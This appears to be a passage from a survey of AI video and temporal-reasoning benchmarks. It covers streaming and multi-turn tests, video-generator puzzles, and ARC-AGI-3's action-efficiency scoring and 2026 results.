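Ghazanfari and colleagues compared 17 open models on their benchmark, SYNCR, and on two tasks from MVU-Eval, which uses real footage. The rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. After allowing for model size, the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87. They caution that general skill at understanding video could explain this agreement. VideoReasonBench's ranking of five models also matched their order on a public leaderboard based on people's preferences, but five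 models are too few to prove much.

A model that fails on simple simulated objects can still succeed on real footage, although Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that it will inevitably fail. Gemini, for example, scored 80% on the full set of cup clips. Real scenes contain many extra clues, and a model can legitimately track a cup by a scratch on it. Failure on generated video predicts failure on natural video when the natural scene lacks such clues, which may be fairly rare in ordinary use.

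There is even less evidence that success carries over. Kwan and colleagues tested their trained models only on new videos from the same generators, so nobody knows whether the gain from 11.9% to 39.2% would help with videos of a real kitchen or a football match. *MET-Bench* (2025), which presents the same shell-game swaps as either text or pictures, gives some reason for doubt. In a later version, reinforcement learning (training by reward) greatly improved open models' tracking in the format they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to the other.

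## Do longer or live videos test more reasoning over time?

The clips in TimeBlind and Video-MME-Logical last from a few seconds to about twenty seconds. Models usually score lower on longer videos, but the difficulty can come from having to find the right moment, remember it, or combine it with other moments. A benchmark can use hour-long videos and still include questions that a model can answer from one frame.

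A question from *OVO-Bench* (2025), a test of live video described below, illustrates the difficulty of finding the right moment. It asks what colour the smoke detector in a home is, and the detector is visible at 1:10. The question would be harder in an hour-long recording, because 256 frames spread evenly over an hour are 14 seconds apart and could all miss the detector. Models that choose which parts of a video to inspect have an advantage here. But even in the longer video, one frame showing the detector would be enough to answer the question.

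When a model watches a video live and gets the question only at the end, it must have remembered a detail that seemed unimportant at the time, but the answer still depends on only one frame. Even a question that seems to require combining several moments can be answered from one frame. For example, a viewer could find a team's total points in an hour-long match by adding up every basket or by reading the final scoreboard.

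Questions about long videos often need only a single frame. *VideoZeroBench* (2026) has 500 questions about videos that average 11 minutes. Of these, 216 need only a single frame, and another 129 need a long stretch of video or several moments that are far apart.

### Certificate length

Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023), in *EgoSchema*, proposed measuring how much of a video a question needs. A question's certificate is the smallest set of subclips that would convince a person who hasn't watched the rest that the marked answer is right, and the certificate length is their total duration. For the smoke detector, that length is a fraction of a second however long the recording is, because the measure deliberately doesn't count the work of finding the right moment.

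By convention, the minimum length is 0.1 seconds, and two subclips less than five seconds apart count as one subclip that includes the gap. Five one-second glimpses with four-second gaps between them therefore have a certificate length of 21 seconds, while the same glimpses with six-second gaps would have a certificate length of five seconds.

Mangalam and colleagues estimated certificate lengths for 15 datasets. For their own, EgoSchema, they used 100 random questions, each about a three-minute clip, and found a median of about 100 seconds. The next longest certificate length was roughly 18 seconds, 5.7 times shorter, and those of the other datasets were at least ten times shorter than EgoSchema's. Certificate length was only weakly related to clip length. In MAD, a dataset of film footage, the clips average 110 minutes, but the moments a model has to find average 4.1 seconds.

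EgoSchema's certificates are long because annotators discarded any question with a certificate under 30 seconds. Language models wrote the questions from people's narrations of first-person videos, and many ask what someone was doing overall. In 2023, the best model scored 32.1% and people scored about 76%, with chance at 20%.

But confirming an answer takes more evidence than choosing one. A person may need 100 seconds of video to be sure that nothing contradicts the marked answer, but much less to see which of five options fits best. People still scored 67.0% with under a minute per question, which is less than the length of the median certificate.

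Later audits found that models could exploit this too. Lim and colleagues found that models could answer many video questions from captions alone, and a few captions can be enough to convey what someone was doing overall. *TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2026) found that 390 of the 500 EgoSchema questions it tested were insensitive to which frames the models saw. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because clues spread through a whole clip appear in almost any selection of frames. The models also averaged only 38% even with evenly spaced frames, which further weakens the evidence.

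A long certificate shows that the evidence is spread out, but not that a model has to see most of it or follow its order. EgoSchema is also no longer very hard. *StreamReady* (Azad, Vineet and Rawat, 2026) reports 70.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Questions that need several moments

*MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,515 questions written by people, each with a reasoning trace that explains how to reach the answer. The traces average 92 words and four timestamps. The 223 videos average 12 minutes, and the longest is over an hour and a half. Each question has five options and is meant to require at least two skills, such as reading and counting.

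One question asks what colours the aliens in a video speak in. Two aliens have green captions at 6:04 and another has red ones at 8:29, so the answer requires both moments. Another question requires putting the moon's gravity, given at 2:26, into an equation shown at 3:16. Both questions combine distant moments, but neither depends on their order. Other questions need only a short stretch of video, such as one that asks how often the ball changes hands in a 12-second basketball play.

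Four text-only tests gave scores between 18.9% and 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and adding a transcript raised the best score to only 29.2%. With the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.2%, GPT-4.1 54.0% and Qwen2.5-VL 35.1%, while people scored 92.5%. All the models did worse on longer videos. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example as the main test in *VLX-VR* (2026), but these scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

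Readers can also use the traces to see where a model went wrong. Nagrani and colleagues had people rate 400 explanations by three models, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| What people rated | Typical error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | Using the wrong part of the video | 0.44 |
| Perception | Misreading an object, action or piece of text | 0.63 |
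| Completeness | Leaving out a necessary step | 0.73 |
| Logic | Making a wrong inference or calculation | 0.77 |

Some explanations had serious errors even though the final answer was right. One question asks how many cars pass while a man speaks for the first time. He speaks from 0:05 to 0:48, but one model placed his speech at around 7:15 and still gave the correct answer, 11. Another model had to add up the numbers printed on an electrical connector. It guessed the numbers, got a total of 8, and then chose the correct option, 348.34, as the closest match.

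Missing frames may explain some of the localization errors, since 256 frames of a 12-minute video are about three seconds apart. But giving Gemini 2.5 Pro four times as many frames raised its score only from 64.7% to 66.2%, so missing frames probably don't explain most of its mistakes.

An AI judge can mark the explanations more cheaply, but it needs the human-written traces to judge timing. Its average score for temporal localization was 0.71 without the traces and 0.43 with them, compared with a human rating of 0.44. The traces also raised its correlation with the human ratings of temporal localization from 0.56 to 0.79. For logic, the correlation was about 0.2 with or without them.

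Newer benchmarks check more directly whether a question needs several moments. *TRACE* (2026) introduces VES-Bench, whose questions average 3.4 separate pieces of evidence, each about 16 seconds long, in videos that average seven minutes. To check that every piece is necessary, a person and a vision model try to answer each question with one piece missing. The question stays only if both judge that no incomplete set is enough to answer it.

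*Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) does the reverse check, giving a model only the cited clips to test whether they are sufficient to recover the answer. Using both checks would approximate an automatic version of Mangalam and colleagues' certificate. The VES-Bench evidence totals about 55 seconds per question, roughly half of EgoSchema's median, yet its questions more reliably require a model to combine moments.

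### Answering while the video runs

In a live or streaming test, the question arrives while the video is running, and the model may use only what it has seen so far. *OVO-Bench* (Niu, Li et al., 2025) has 2,814 questions about 644 videos, grouped by whether the evidence appears before, at or after the moment the question is asked. The right answer can depend on that moment. For a question about the name and number on the back of a person's jacket, the answer is "Gus, 83" at 1:43, "Moteea, 18" at 5:09 and "Laffont, 00" at 7:46.

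When the evidence for an answer comes later in the video, the model has to wait for it. In one video, a woman is walking towards a man at 5:10, and the question is what she does with him. She walks past him at 5:17, so a model that answers at 5:10 can only guess.

Most models can't take in a continuous stream, so Niu and colleagues cut the video at the moment of the question and give the model everything up to that point. For the waiting tasks, they repeat this at several times. In the example above, they ask at 5:10, 5:13, 5:19, 5:27 and 5:47 whether the video has shown enough to answer. The correct reply is no the first two times and yes the last three. A model that always says yes therefore gets three of the five right, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to *OVO-Bench* that this strategy scores above zero.

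*StreamForest* (2025) reports that people score 92.8% on the whole benchmark, while its own model, which has a special memory for past events, scores 55.6%. Memory mattered less than one might expect. In *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary models only the last few frames before each question, at 1 FPS. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the questions about the present and the past.

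| What the model receives | Questions about the present | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|
| The video so far, at 1 FPS | 59.9% | 44.7% |
| The last 16 frames | 74.5% | 48.9% |
| The last 4 frames | 78.4% | 51.9% |
| The last 2 frames | 75.0% | 49.5% |
| People | 93.2% | 92.3% |

The first row may come from a different set-up, so prompts or settings could explain part of its gap from the other rows. But Qwen3-VL-8B also outscored every specialized streaming model in the comparison on the real-time visual understanding part of *StreamingBench* (2024), where it reached 80.6% with four frames.

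A model can answer 52% of questions about the past from the last four frames partly because many have few options, and probably also because some clues are still visible at the end. The past category also includes questions whose correct answer is "Unable to answer", which Shen and colleagues argue don't test memory. When they added relevant clips from earlier in the video, scores rose by 7.1 points on recalling events and 6.1 on the order of actions, but fell by 8.1 on reading text in the current scene. Memory therefore does help with some of the questions, but an overall average hides this because half of *OVO-Bench*'s 12 tasks are about the present.

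Shen and colleagues recommend separate scores for perception and memory. *EOV-Bench* (2026) similarly sorts its 4,337 questions by whether they need current evidence, past evidence or both. Its 49 videos average 66 minutes. Its makers chose the evidence before writing each question, so they could plan which moments a model would have to connect.

### What is a badly timed answer worth?

*OVO-Bench* scores live models by multiplying the mark for a correct answer by 2^(−p × delay). In most of the waiting tasks p is 0.5, so a delay of two time units halves the mark. As printed, the formula would also double the mark for a correct guess made two units early.

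Azad and colleagues penalize early answers much more than late ones. Their benchmark, ProReady-QA, marks when the evidence for each answer starts and ends. If a typical piece of evidence lasts ten seconds, a correct answer five seconds before it starts keeps about

2 / (1 + e³) ≈ 9.5%

of its timing credit, while one given five seconds after it ends keeps about 50%. They then multiply accuracy by the average timing score. Their own model has an accuracy of 56.4% and a timing score of 0.69, which would give 0.39, but their table lists 0.53. Multiplying question by question could explain the difference, if the model's correct answers were better timed than its wrong ones.

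Neither rule deals with a model that keeps talking. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested this with 1,060 tasks, such as "Tell me when the water boils". Timing credit falls steadily to zero over five seconds, and a separate silence score falls with each premature or repeated reply. The overall score for such a task is

(content accuracy + H) / 2

where H is the harmonic mean of the timing and silence scores, which is zero if either of them is zero. Suppose the water boils at 60 seconds and the model correctly says so at 62. Its timing score is 60, its silence score is 100, H is 75 and its overall score is 87.5. If it had also raised a false alarm at 40 seconds, its silence score would be zero and its overall score would drop to 50.

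The benchmark also includes 69 videos in which the event never happens and 53 sets of near misses, which are moments that resemble the event but don't count. The near misses work a little like minimal pairs, since the scene stays the same and only what happens there changes.

Most systems either replied too often or missed events. When software prompted Qwen3-VL-8B every second to decide whether to reply, it scored 77.8 for timing and 10.9 for silence. In one video with four green lights, it replied 104 times, and 95 of those replies were repetitions. JoyAI-VL, a system designed for live use, replied three times in the same video and missed three of the four lights. It also replied in 89.9% of the videos where nothing should have triggered a reply.

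The silence score partly measures the harness, the software that controls what input and history the model receives, rather than the model's understanding of events. The harness gave Qwen3-VL-8B a new prompt every second, with no record of its previous replies. Keeping those replies in the prompt raised the silence scores of all six open models on which Song and colleagues tested the change.

People scored only 53.6 overall, probably in part because five seconds is a short time to notice an event and respond. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent scored 61.2 on a subset of the tasks, but this kind of agent took about half a minute to decide what to do at each one-second step, with the video clock paused in the meantime. Its score reflects what it could work out from the video so far and doesn't show that it could keep up with a real kitchen.

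Song and colleagues also compared eight systems' live scores with their scores when given the whole video. The correlations were 0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for silence. Eight systems are too few for precise estimates, but there is no sign that systems that do better with the whole video are more likely to speak at the right times.

### Are live tests still static?

Questions about the past or present in *OVO-Bench* are static, because the model receives a fixed recording up to a certain point and answers once. Waiting tasks are less static, because the model repeatedly decides whether to speak, and a system that remembers its earlier replies can take them into account. But the model's replies can't change what happens in the recording, even if it warns that a pot is about to boil over.

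In one experiment, Song and colleagues deleted the premature replies, repeated replies and false alarms from Qwen3-VL-8B's recorded output and scored the rest again. The overall score rose by 32.3 points on the tasks they used. They didn't have to rerun the test because the model's replies had no effect on the video. In a real kitchen, a cook might have believed the first false alarm and taken the pot off the stove, so the water would never have boiled.

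## What changes when each step depends on the one before?

In the cups game, each swap builds on the last, but the model usually answers only once, at the end. In other tests, the model answers at every step, and each answer sets up the next question. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a broken bicycle and has to pick the damaged part, then the tool that fits that part, then the picture of a successful repair. If it picks the wrong part, it will probably pick the wrong tool too. Questions about the bicycle's colour, its number of wheels and the weather would be independent, because a mistake on one would not affect the others.

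Researchers use "multi-turn" both for tests whose later questions depend on earlier turns and for tests that are lists of separate questions. A designer can tell them apart by asking each later question without the earlier turns. If models answer just as well, the questions don't depend on those turns.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 90% per step, it completes eight steps 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of chain that a model completes with success rate s:

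H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 90% of steps right can complete about 7 steps in a row half the time, while one that gets 99% right can complete about 69. A test of single questions would show only a nine-point difference between them.

Real errors are rarely independent or equally likely at every step. In every row of this table, each task has eight steps, and the model gets 90% of them right on average.

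| How the errors fall | Tasks with all eight steps right |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 43% |
| Never more than one in a task | 20% |
| Mostly at one hard step (30% accuracy there, 98.6% elsewhere) | 27% |
| Mostly in hard tasks (82% accuracy in half the tasks, 98% in the rest) | 53% |
| All in the same tenth of the tasks | 90% |

The completion rate rises when errors cluster in certain tasks, as on TimeBlind, but falls when they cluster at one step of every task. *LEAD* (2026) examines hard steps in a text puzzle about jumping checkers. Having models work out eight moves ahead made them more accurate on the hardest moves, although o4-mini became slightly less accurate on the easy ones.

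Recovering from mistakes lets a model get more final answers right, but it doesn't increase the number of runs with no mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 50% chance of getting back on track at the next. After eight steps, it would score 83% on a test that marks only the final answer and 43% on a test that requires every step to be right.

### Chains made of pictures

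*VisChainBench* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,457 tasks built from 20,431 images, with up to six turns and 27 images per task. Most of the tasks are about everyday jobs, engineering or information technology. The model usually chooses the picture that shows the right next step. Some tasks include a short written question. In others, the question is also given in pictures, and the only text is a general instruction to choose a numbered option.

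Several AI models did most of the work of building the test. Llama 3.3 wrote the procedures and split them into steps. One copy of Qwen2-VL turned the steps into search terms for online images, and another rejected images that did not fit. Qwen2-VL then took the test, and six human annotators reviewed the tasks, concentrating on those where its answers differed from the answer key.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
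|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions, several turns: answers right | 77.7% | 82.0% | 71.4% |
| Written questions, several turns: tasks completed | 31.6% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| Pictures only, several turns: answers right | 75.8% | 75.8% | 57.9% |
| Pictures only, several turns: tasks completed | 30.0% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Pictures only, one turn: answers right | 71.7% | 70.7% | 25.9% |

In the picture-only chains, GPT-4o and Gemini got the same share of answers right, but GPT-4o completed many more tasks, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. (Lyu and colleagues' overall column puts GPT-4o ahead by 73.9% to 68.0%, but averaging the three task types as they describe would give 75.0% for GPT-4o and 76.2% for Gemini.) Small gains per step also had large effects on task completion. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B reasoned step by step on everyday picture-only chains, it got 70.8% of answers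 right, up from 64.6%, and completed 24.2% of tasks, up from 10.0%. All of these models are old by December 2026 standards.

In some of the tasks, the steps depend little on one another. Lyu and colleagues meant later questions to depend on earlier choices, but in their example about making tea, a model could answer the second question without having seen the first. The model first picks a kettle of boiling water and then a tea bag in a cup, and the wrong options for the second step are sugar, instant coffee and a bottle of water. In the picture-only chains, each turn also starts with a picture of the current situation, which gives a model that has gone wrong a chance to start afresh.

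### Whose earlier answers does the model see?

When a model gets a step wrong, the tester can let it continue from its mistake or replace the mistake with the correct answer. Letting it continue shows how it would do without help, including whether it recovers. But one early error can spoil every later answer, and the score then doesn't show whether the model could have done the later steps. Supplying the correct answer tests each step separately, but it hides how errors spread and whether the model recovers from them.

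As a compromise, Sinha and colleagues let the model keep its own answers for some of their scores. They count a step as right if it correctly updates the previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. For example, if the model wrongly answers that the ball is under cup D, and D then swaps places with B, "B" counts as correct.

When the answers are single letters and only perfect chains count, it shouldn't matter whether the record shows the model's own earlier answers or the correct ones. The two records are identical until the first error, and by then the task has already failed. The choice does affect step accuracy, because a model's past errors can cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a text task in which models kept a running total over many turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models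 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Planted errors did not have this effect on Qwen3's thinking models, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs with images. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five small models with and without their earlier replies. When the replies were included, one measure of invented content rose by 11.7 points, and the models covered less of each image because they tended to repeat and extend what they had already claimed.

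In *MULTIVERSE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of record in conversations. Their benchmark has 647 conversations, each about one image and usually four turns long. GPT-4o wrote the conversations so that the questions get harder, and people removed conversations that had wrong answers, an unnatural flow or questions that didn't need the image. GPT-4o also marks each reply by multiplying the share of a checklist it satisfies by a quality rating out of 100, so a reply that satisfies 80% of the checklist and is rated 70 scores 56.

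GPT-4o had the highest average score, 49.6, but this does not mean it failed half of the conversations. Its lead of about 1.5 points over Qwen2.5-VL-7B also means little, because GPT-4o judged the replies against reference answers it had written.

Those averages come from conversations whose history contained GPT-4o's reference answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weak model, improved from 9.1 on the first turn to 31.8 on the fourth, even though the questions got harder. When models continued from their own replies instead, scores fell, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell the most, by 44.64%. This must be a relative drop, from about 48 to about 27, because a drop of 44.64 points would leave an average of about 3. Qwen scored 52 on the first turn, which is the same in both conditions, so its four-turn average can't be below 13.

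Accumulated errors are only one possible reason for the drop. The reference answers also show a model what style of reply GPT-4o prefers, and Lee and colleagues suspect that a difference in style explains Qwen's unusually large gap.

### When the model has to ask

In a conversation, each step can also depend on the one before because the model has to gather the information it needs. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) had models identify pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes from among 12 to 18 candidates. GPT-5.4 played a partner who knew which picture was the target. The researchers varied how much information the model received at the start.

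| Correct choices | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail, questions allowed | No description, yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Five well-chosen yes/no questions can single out one of 18 pictures, but all eight models did worst when they had to start from nothing. Gemini matches descriptions to pictures far better than GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 did slightly better in the last column, which a test with full descriptions would not have shown.

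The models rarely recovered from earlier mistakes. They could change earlier choices when they had a description to start from, but fewer than 2% of choices changed. Of the 49 changes, 26 corrected a mistake, 5 made a right answer wrong, and 18 replaced one wrong answer with another. Gemini corrected a mistake in 13 of its 17 changes, and GPT-5.4 in none of its six.

People outscored every model overall, by 6.8 points for Gemini under its best conditions and by 25.3 for GPT-5.5. That comparison favours people, because Wang and Rambow took the descriptions from conversations in which the human partners had succeeded. Those people had also worked under different rules. The last column is also hard to interpret, because a model may ask poor questions, forget the replies, fail to combine them or misread the pictures, and Wang and Rambow say their design can't fully separate these causes.

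### When the answer is a video

A video generator can answer a puzzle by showing the solution, such as a line moving through a maze. The answer is then a sequence, and the video can end correctly even if earlier steps are wrong. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that reaches the cheese by passing through the maze's walls.

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested video models on 50 puzzles where the process matters. Google's Veo 3.1 solved 66% when judged by the last frame alone, but 30% when judged by the whole video. OpenAI's Sora 2 dropped from 70% to 24%. On the paper's 309-item benchmark, GPT-5 checks sampled frames and passes a video only if at least one frame reaches the goal and every frame obeys the rules. Sora 2 scored 23.3% and Veo 3.1 scored 20.3%.

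The second condition makes the score depend on how many frames the judge sees. As the sampling rate rose from one frame every two seconds to two frames per second, Veo's score fell from 28.2% to 15.4%, and Sora's from 28.0% to 21.9%. More frames reveal more real errors but also give the judge more chances to report false ones. *V-ReasonBench* warns that AI judges can confuse the order of events or hallucinate missing steps.

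*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases its main results on human judgments. Its benchmark has more than 1,000 items, from editing an object in a clip to solving logic problems. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 passed 61% of the editing tasks but about 21% of the logic tasks. Sora 2 passed 39% of its logic tasks, but it accepts fewer kinds of input and was tested on a different set of items. The researchers also trained an automatic judge by refining its instructions. Its rank correlation with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 for perception and 0.58 for physics and logic.

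In another test, which used linked turns, a video model played a teacher. A child misidentifies the colour of a car on a card, and the model has to generate an encouraging reply, then praise the child for getting it right. The best models passed the first turn less than 10% of the time and never passed the second. When a language model interpreted the conversation and wrote the script, the two systems tested succeeded in 26% and 34% of conversations. Similar help raised Seedance 2.0's logic score from 21% to 49%. The video models could therefore show many solutions that they had failed to work out, and a single pass rate doesn't distinguish failures of reasoning from failures of generation.

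Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, separate some of these abilities by rating videos from 1 to 5 on picture quality, obeying the rules, and reaching intermediate milestones and the final goal. A good milestone rating doesn't prove that the model reasoned from one milestone to the next. Many video generators use diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it over many passes. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reasoning in such models happens mainly across these passes, not from frame to frame. The frames show a proposed solution, but not necessarily the order in which the model worked out its steps.

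### Do chains measure memory instead?

A model can fail a test with linked steps because it forgot an earlier question or lost track of what the user wanted. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, measured this by asking the same questions directly and in conversations that included the model's own earlier replies. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 93.7% when the question and the relevant clip came together, but 72.3% in conversation. Because the models could answer most of the questions when asked directly, much of the drop came from having to use the conversation.

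Forgetting explains only some of the errors. In one type of task, the model has to apply an earlier question to a new clip, for which the answer is different. Qwen3-Omni could repeat the earlier question 97% of the time but answered it correctly only 82% of the time. Restating the question raised its accuracy to 95%. In a multiple-choice version, restating the question raised accuracy from 58% to 73%, while restating only the answer options raised it to 99%, so most of those errors had little to do with understanding the clip.

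The size of the drop is partly a result of the task design. Sun and colleagues refined their tasks, mainly using Qwen3-Omni, to find questions that were easy to answer directly but harder in conversation. The drop might be smaller in an ordinary conversation.

Failure to follow instructions can also distort the scores, as it probably did in Video-MME-Logical. Lyu and colleagues saw LLaVA identify the right picture but answer in the wrong format, and it got only 10.9% of the written questions right. In the picture-only tasks, a model also has to work out what the question is before it can answer.

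The objection is therefore strong against using a raw chain score to measure visual reasoning, but it doesn't apply equally to everything a model has to remember. Sequential reasoning includes carrying forward the position of a ball, but not remembering which letter stood for "red" three turns ago. A designer can reduce the second kind of memory demand by restating the question and options at every turn, and can measure what remains by also asking each step directly, with the necessary earlier results supplied.

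## What do interactive environments measure that a fixed question cannot?

In most of the tests so far, the designer decides in advance what a model will see. In an interactive environment, that depends partly on the model's own actions.

Suppose a game shows a white block, a red square and a yellow bar, with no instructions. A player presses a key and the block moves left. The player guesses that the aim is to reach the red square and steers the block onto it, but the yellow bar gets shorter, which looks like a penalty. The player now has to drop the guess, think of another possible goal and choose a move to test it.

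A designer could turn this game into a fixed question by recording someone else playing it and asking the model what the rules are. That would test whether the model can infer rules from evidence, but not whether it can explore to find the evidence, because the person in the recording has already done that. The model would also learn from the question what to look for, whereas much of the difficulty of the game is working out what counts as winning.

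The argument for interactive environments is weaker for testing whether a model revises its beliefs. Without an environment, a tester can still give the model some evidence, ask for its view, add a fact that contradicts that view and ask again. But this doesn't show whether the model would have looked for the contradicting fact itself.

### A hidden answer and a budget of questions

Yue and colleagues' framework has two kinds of test. In an interactive proof, a judge knows a hidden answer, and the model has a limited number of rounds to find it. In an interactive game, such as poker, the model plays against other agents for the highest long-term payoff.

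One test uses 46 situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories with a hidden explanation. In each of 20 rounds, the model asks a yes/no question or guesses the explanation. Yue and colleagues found that six models solved none of the puzzles when they had to answer from the story alone. With questions allowed, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 and Qwen3-Max solved two.

The zero is like a good result on a blind test, but Yue and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles whose stories leave out too much to solve directly. Interaction mattered much less in another of their tests, where a model builds a web page to match a target it can't see and asks how its drafts differ from the target. Going from one round to 20 raised Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 53.2 to 57.1 and Kimi K2's by less than 0.2 points. A test can have many turns and still measure mostly what a model can do in one, so designers should also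 publish the score without interaction.

In both tests the judge is another AI model, and a wrong "no" could mislead a player. The players also work from text, so neither test measures visual perception.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a program computes the result of every action. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, and is described in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Foundation's earlier ARC tests were static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. During the preview stage, the Foundation argued on its *ARC-AGI-3* page that static benchmarks "do not have the bandwidth" to measure the full range of intelligence.

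Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game with several levels. The screen is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games use basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, but no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go".

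The Foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps the rest hidden. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet and reserves another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and have mostly different rules. Official scores never come from the public games, because a system could memorise them. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

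Experience with the older tests explains some of this caution. While solving a static puzzle, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles.

The claim that people score 100% means that people can solve every game, although a typical person would not solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

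### Counting actions

Interactive tests have shortcuts too. In an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, a player could solve many levels by trying actions systematically. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that keeps a map of the screens it has visited and the actions it has yet to try. The program does no learning, but it solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels, far more than agents based on the best language models of the time.

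The full benchmark makes this kind of search expensive by comparing the number of actions with what people needed. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The baseline comes from the middle performer among the people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) A level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Here is how a model might do on a five-level game:

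| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 115% (capped) | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The score for the game is the weighted average:

(1 × 100 + 2 × 115 + 3 × 56.25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 39.9%.

The game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of completed levels, which is 10/15 (66.7%) here. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

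The model in this example solved four levels out of five and scored 40%. A model that solved every level with twice the human number of actions would score only 25%. The Foundation also stops a run when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a level solved at that limit earns 4%. A low score can therefore mean that a model was slow, stuck, or both.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model loses no points for reasoning for any length of time between moves, or for using code to simulate the next ten moves if its harness allows that. The score measures how much a model learns from each action, which is narrower than how efficiently it thinks.

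### How far is it a visual test?

The Foundation wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception. Its paper doesn't specify whether the official software sends the grid to a model as text or as a picture. Either would work, since 4,096 coloured cells can be written as 4,096 characters without losing information.

ARC Prize describes three entries that won a prize for progress up to the end of June 2026. Two of them showed the model pictures of the board. The top entry, from the company Tufa Labs, gave the model a picture, the grid as text and a tool for zooming in, and let it choose which to use. Tufa Labs credited its gains partly to using images, so pictures seem to help even when the text contains the same information.

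A good score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a model can follow a video. The cells are never blurred or partly out of view, and the model doesn't have to rely on a sample of frames. Some actions trigger a short animation, but the game then waits as long as necessary for the next move, so it doesn't test whether a player can judge speed or duration in real time. It tests temporal reasoning by requiring the player to connect each action with the change that follows it and still remember the lesson many moves later.

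### From under 1% to 100% in 2026

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50%. A model would get about that score if it solved only the first level of four to six of the 55 semi-private games, at human speed.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping a model's memory between moves. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

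GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100% with an adapter, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported by 18 November. The last three rows of this table show the results that the Foundation released on 4 December, which Faisal covers in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
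| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A score of 100% means that the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems when they keep their memory. A model with that score may still have fallen short of people on some levels, because extra efficiency on one level can make up for a shortfall on another.

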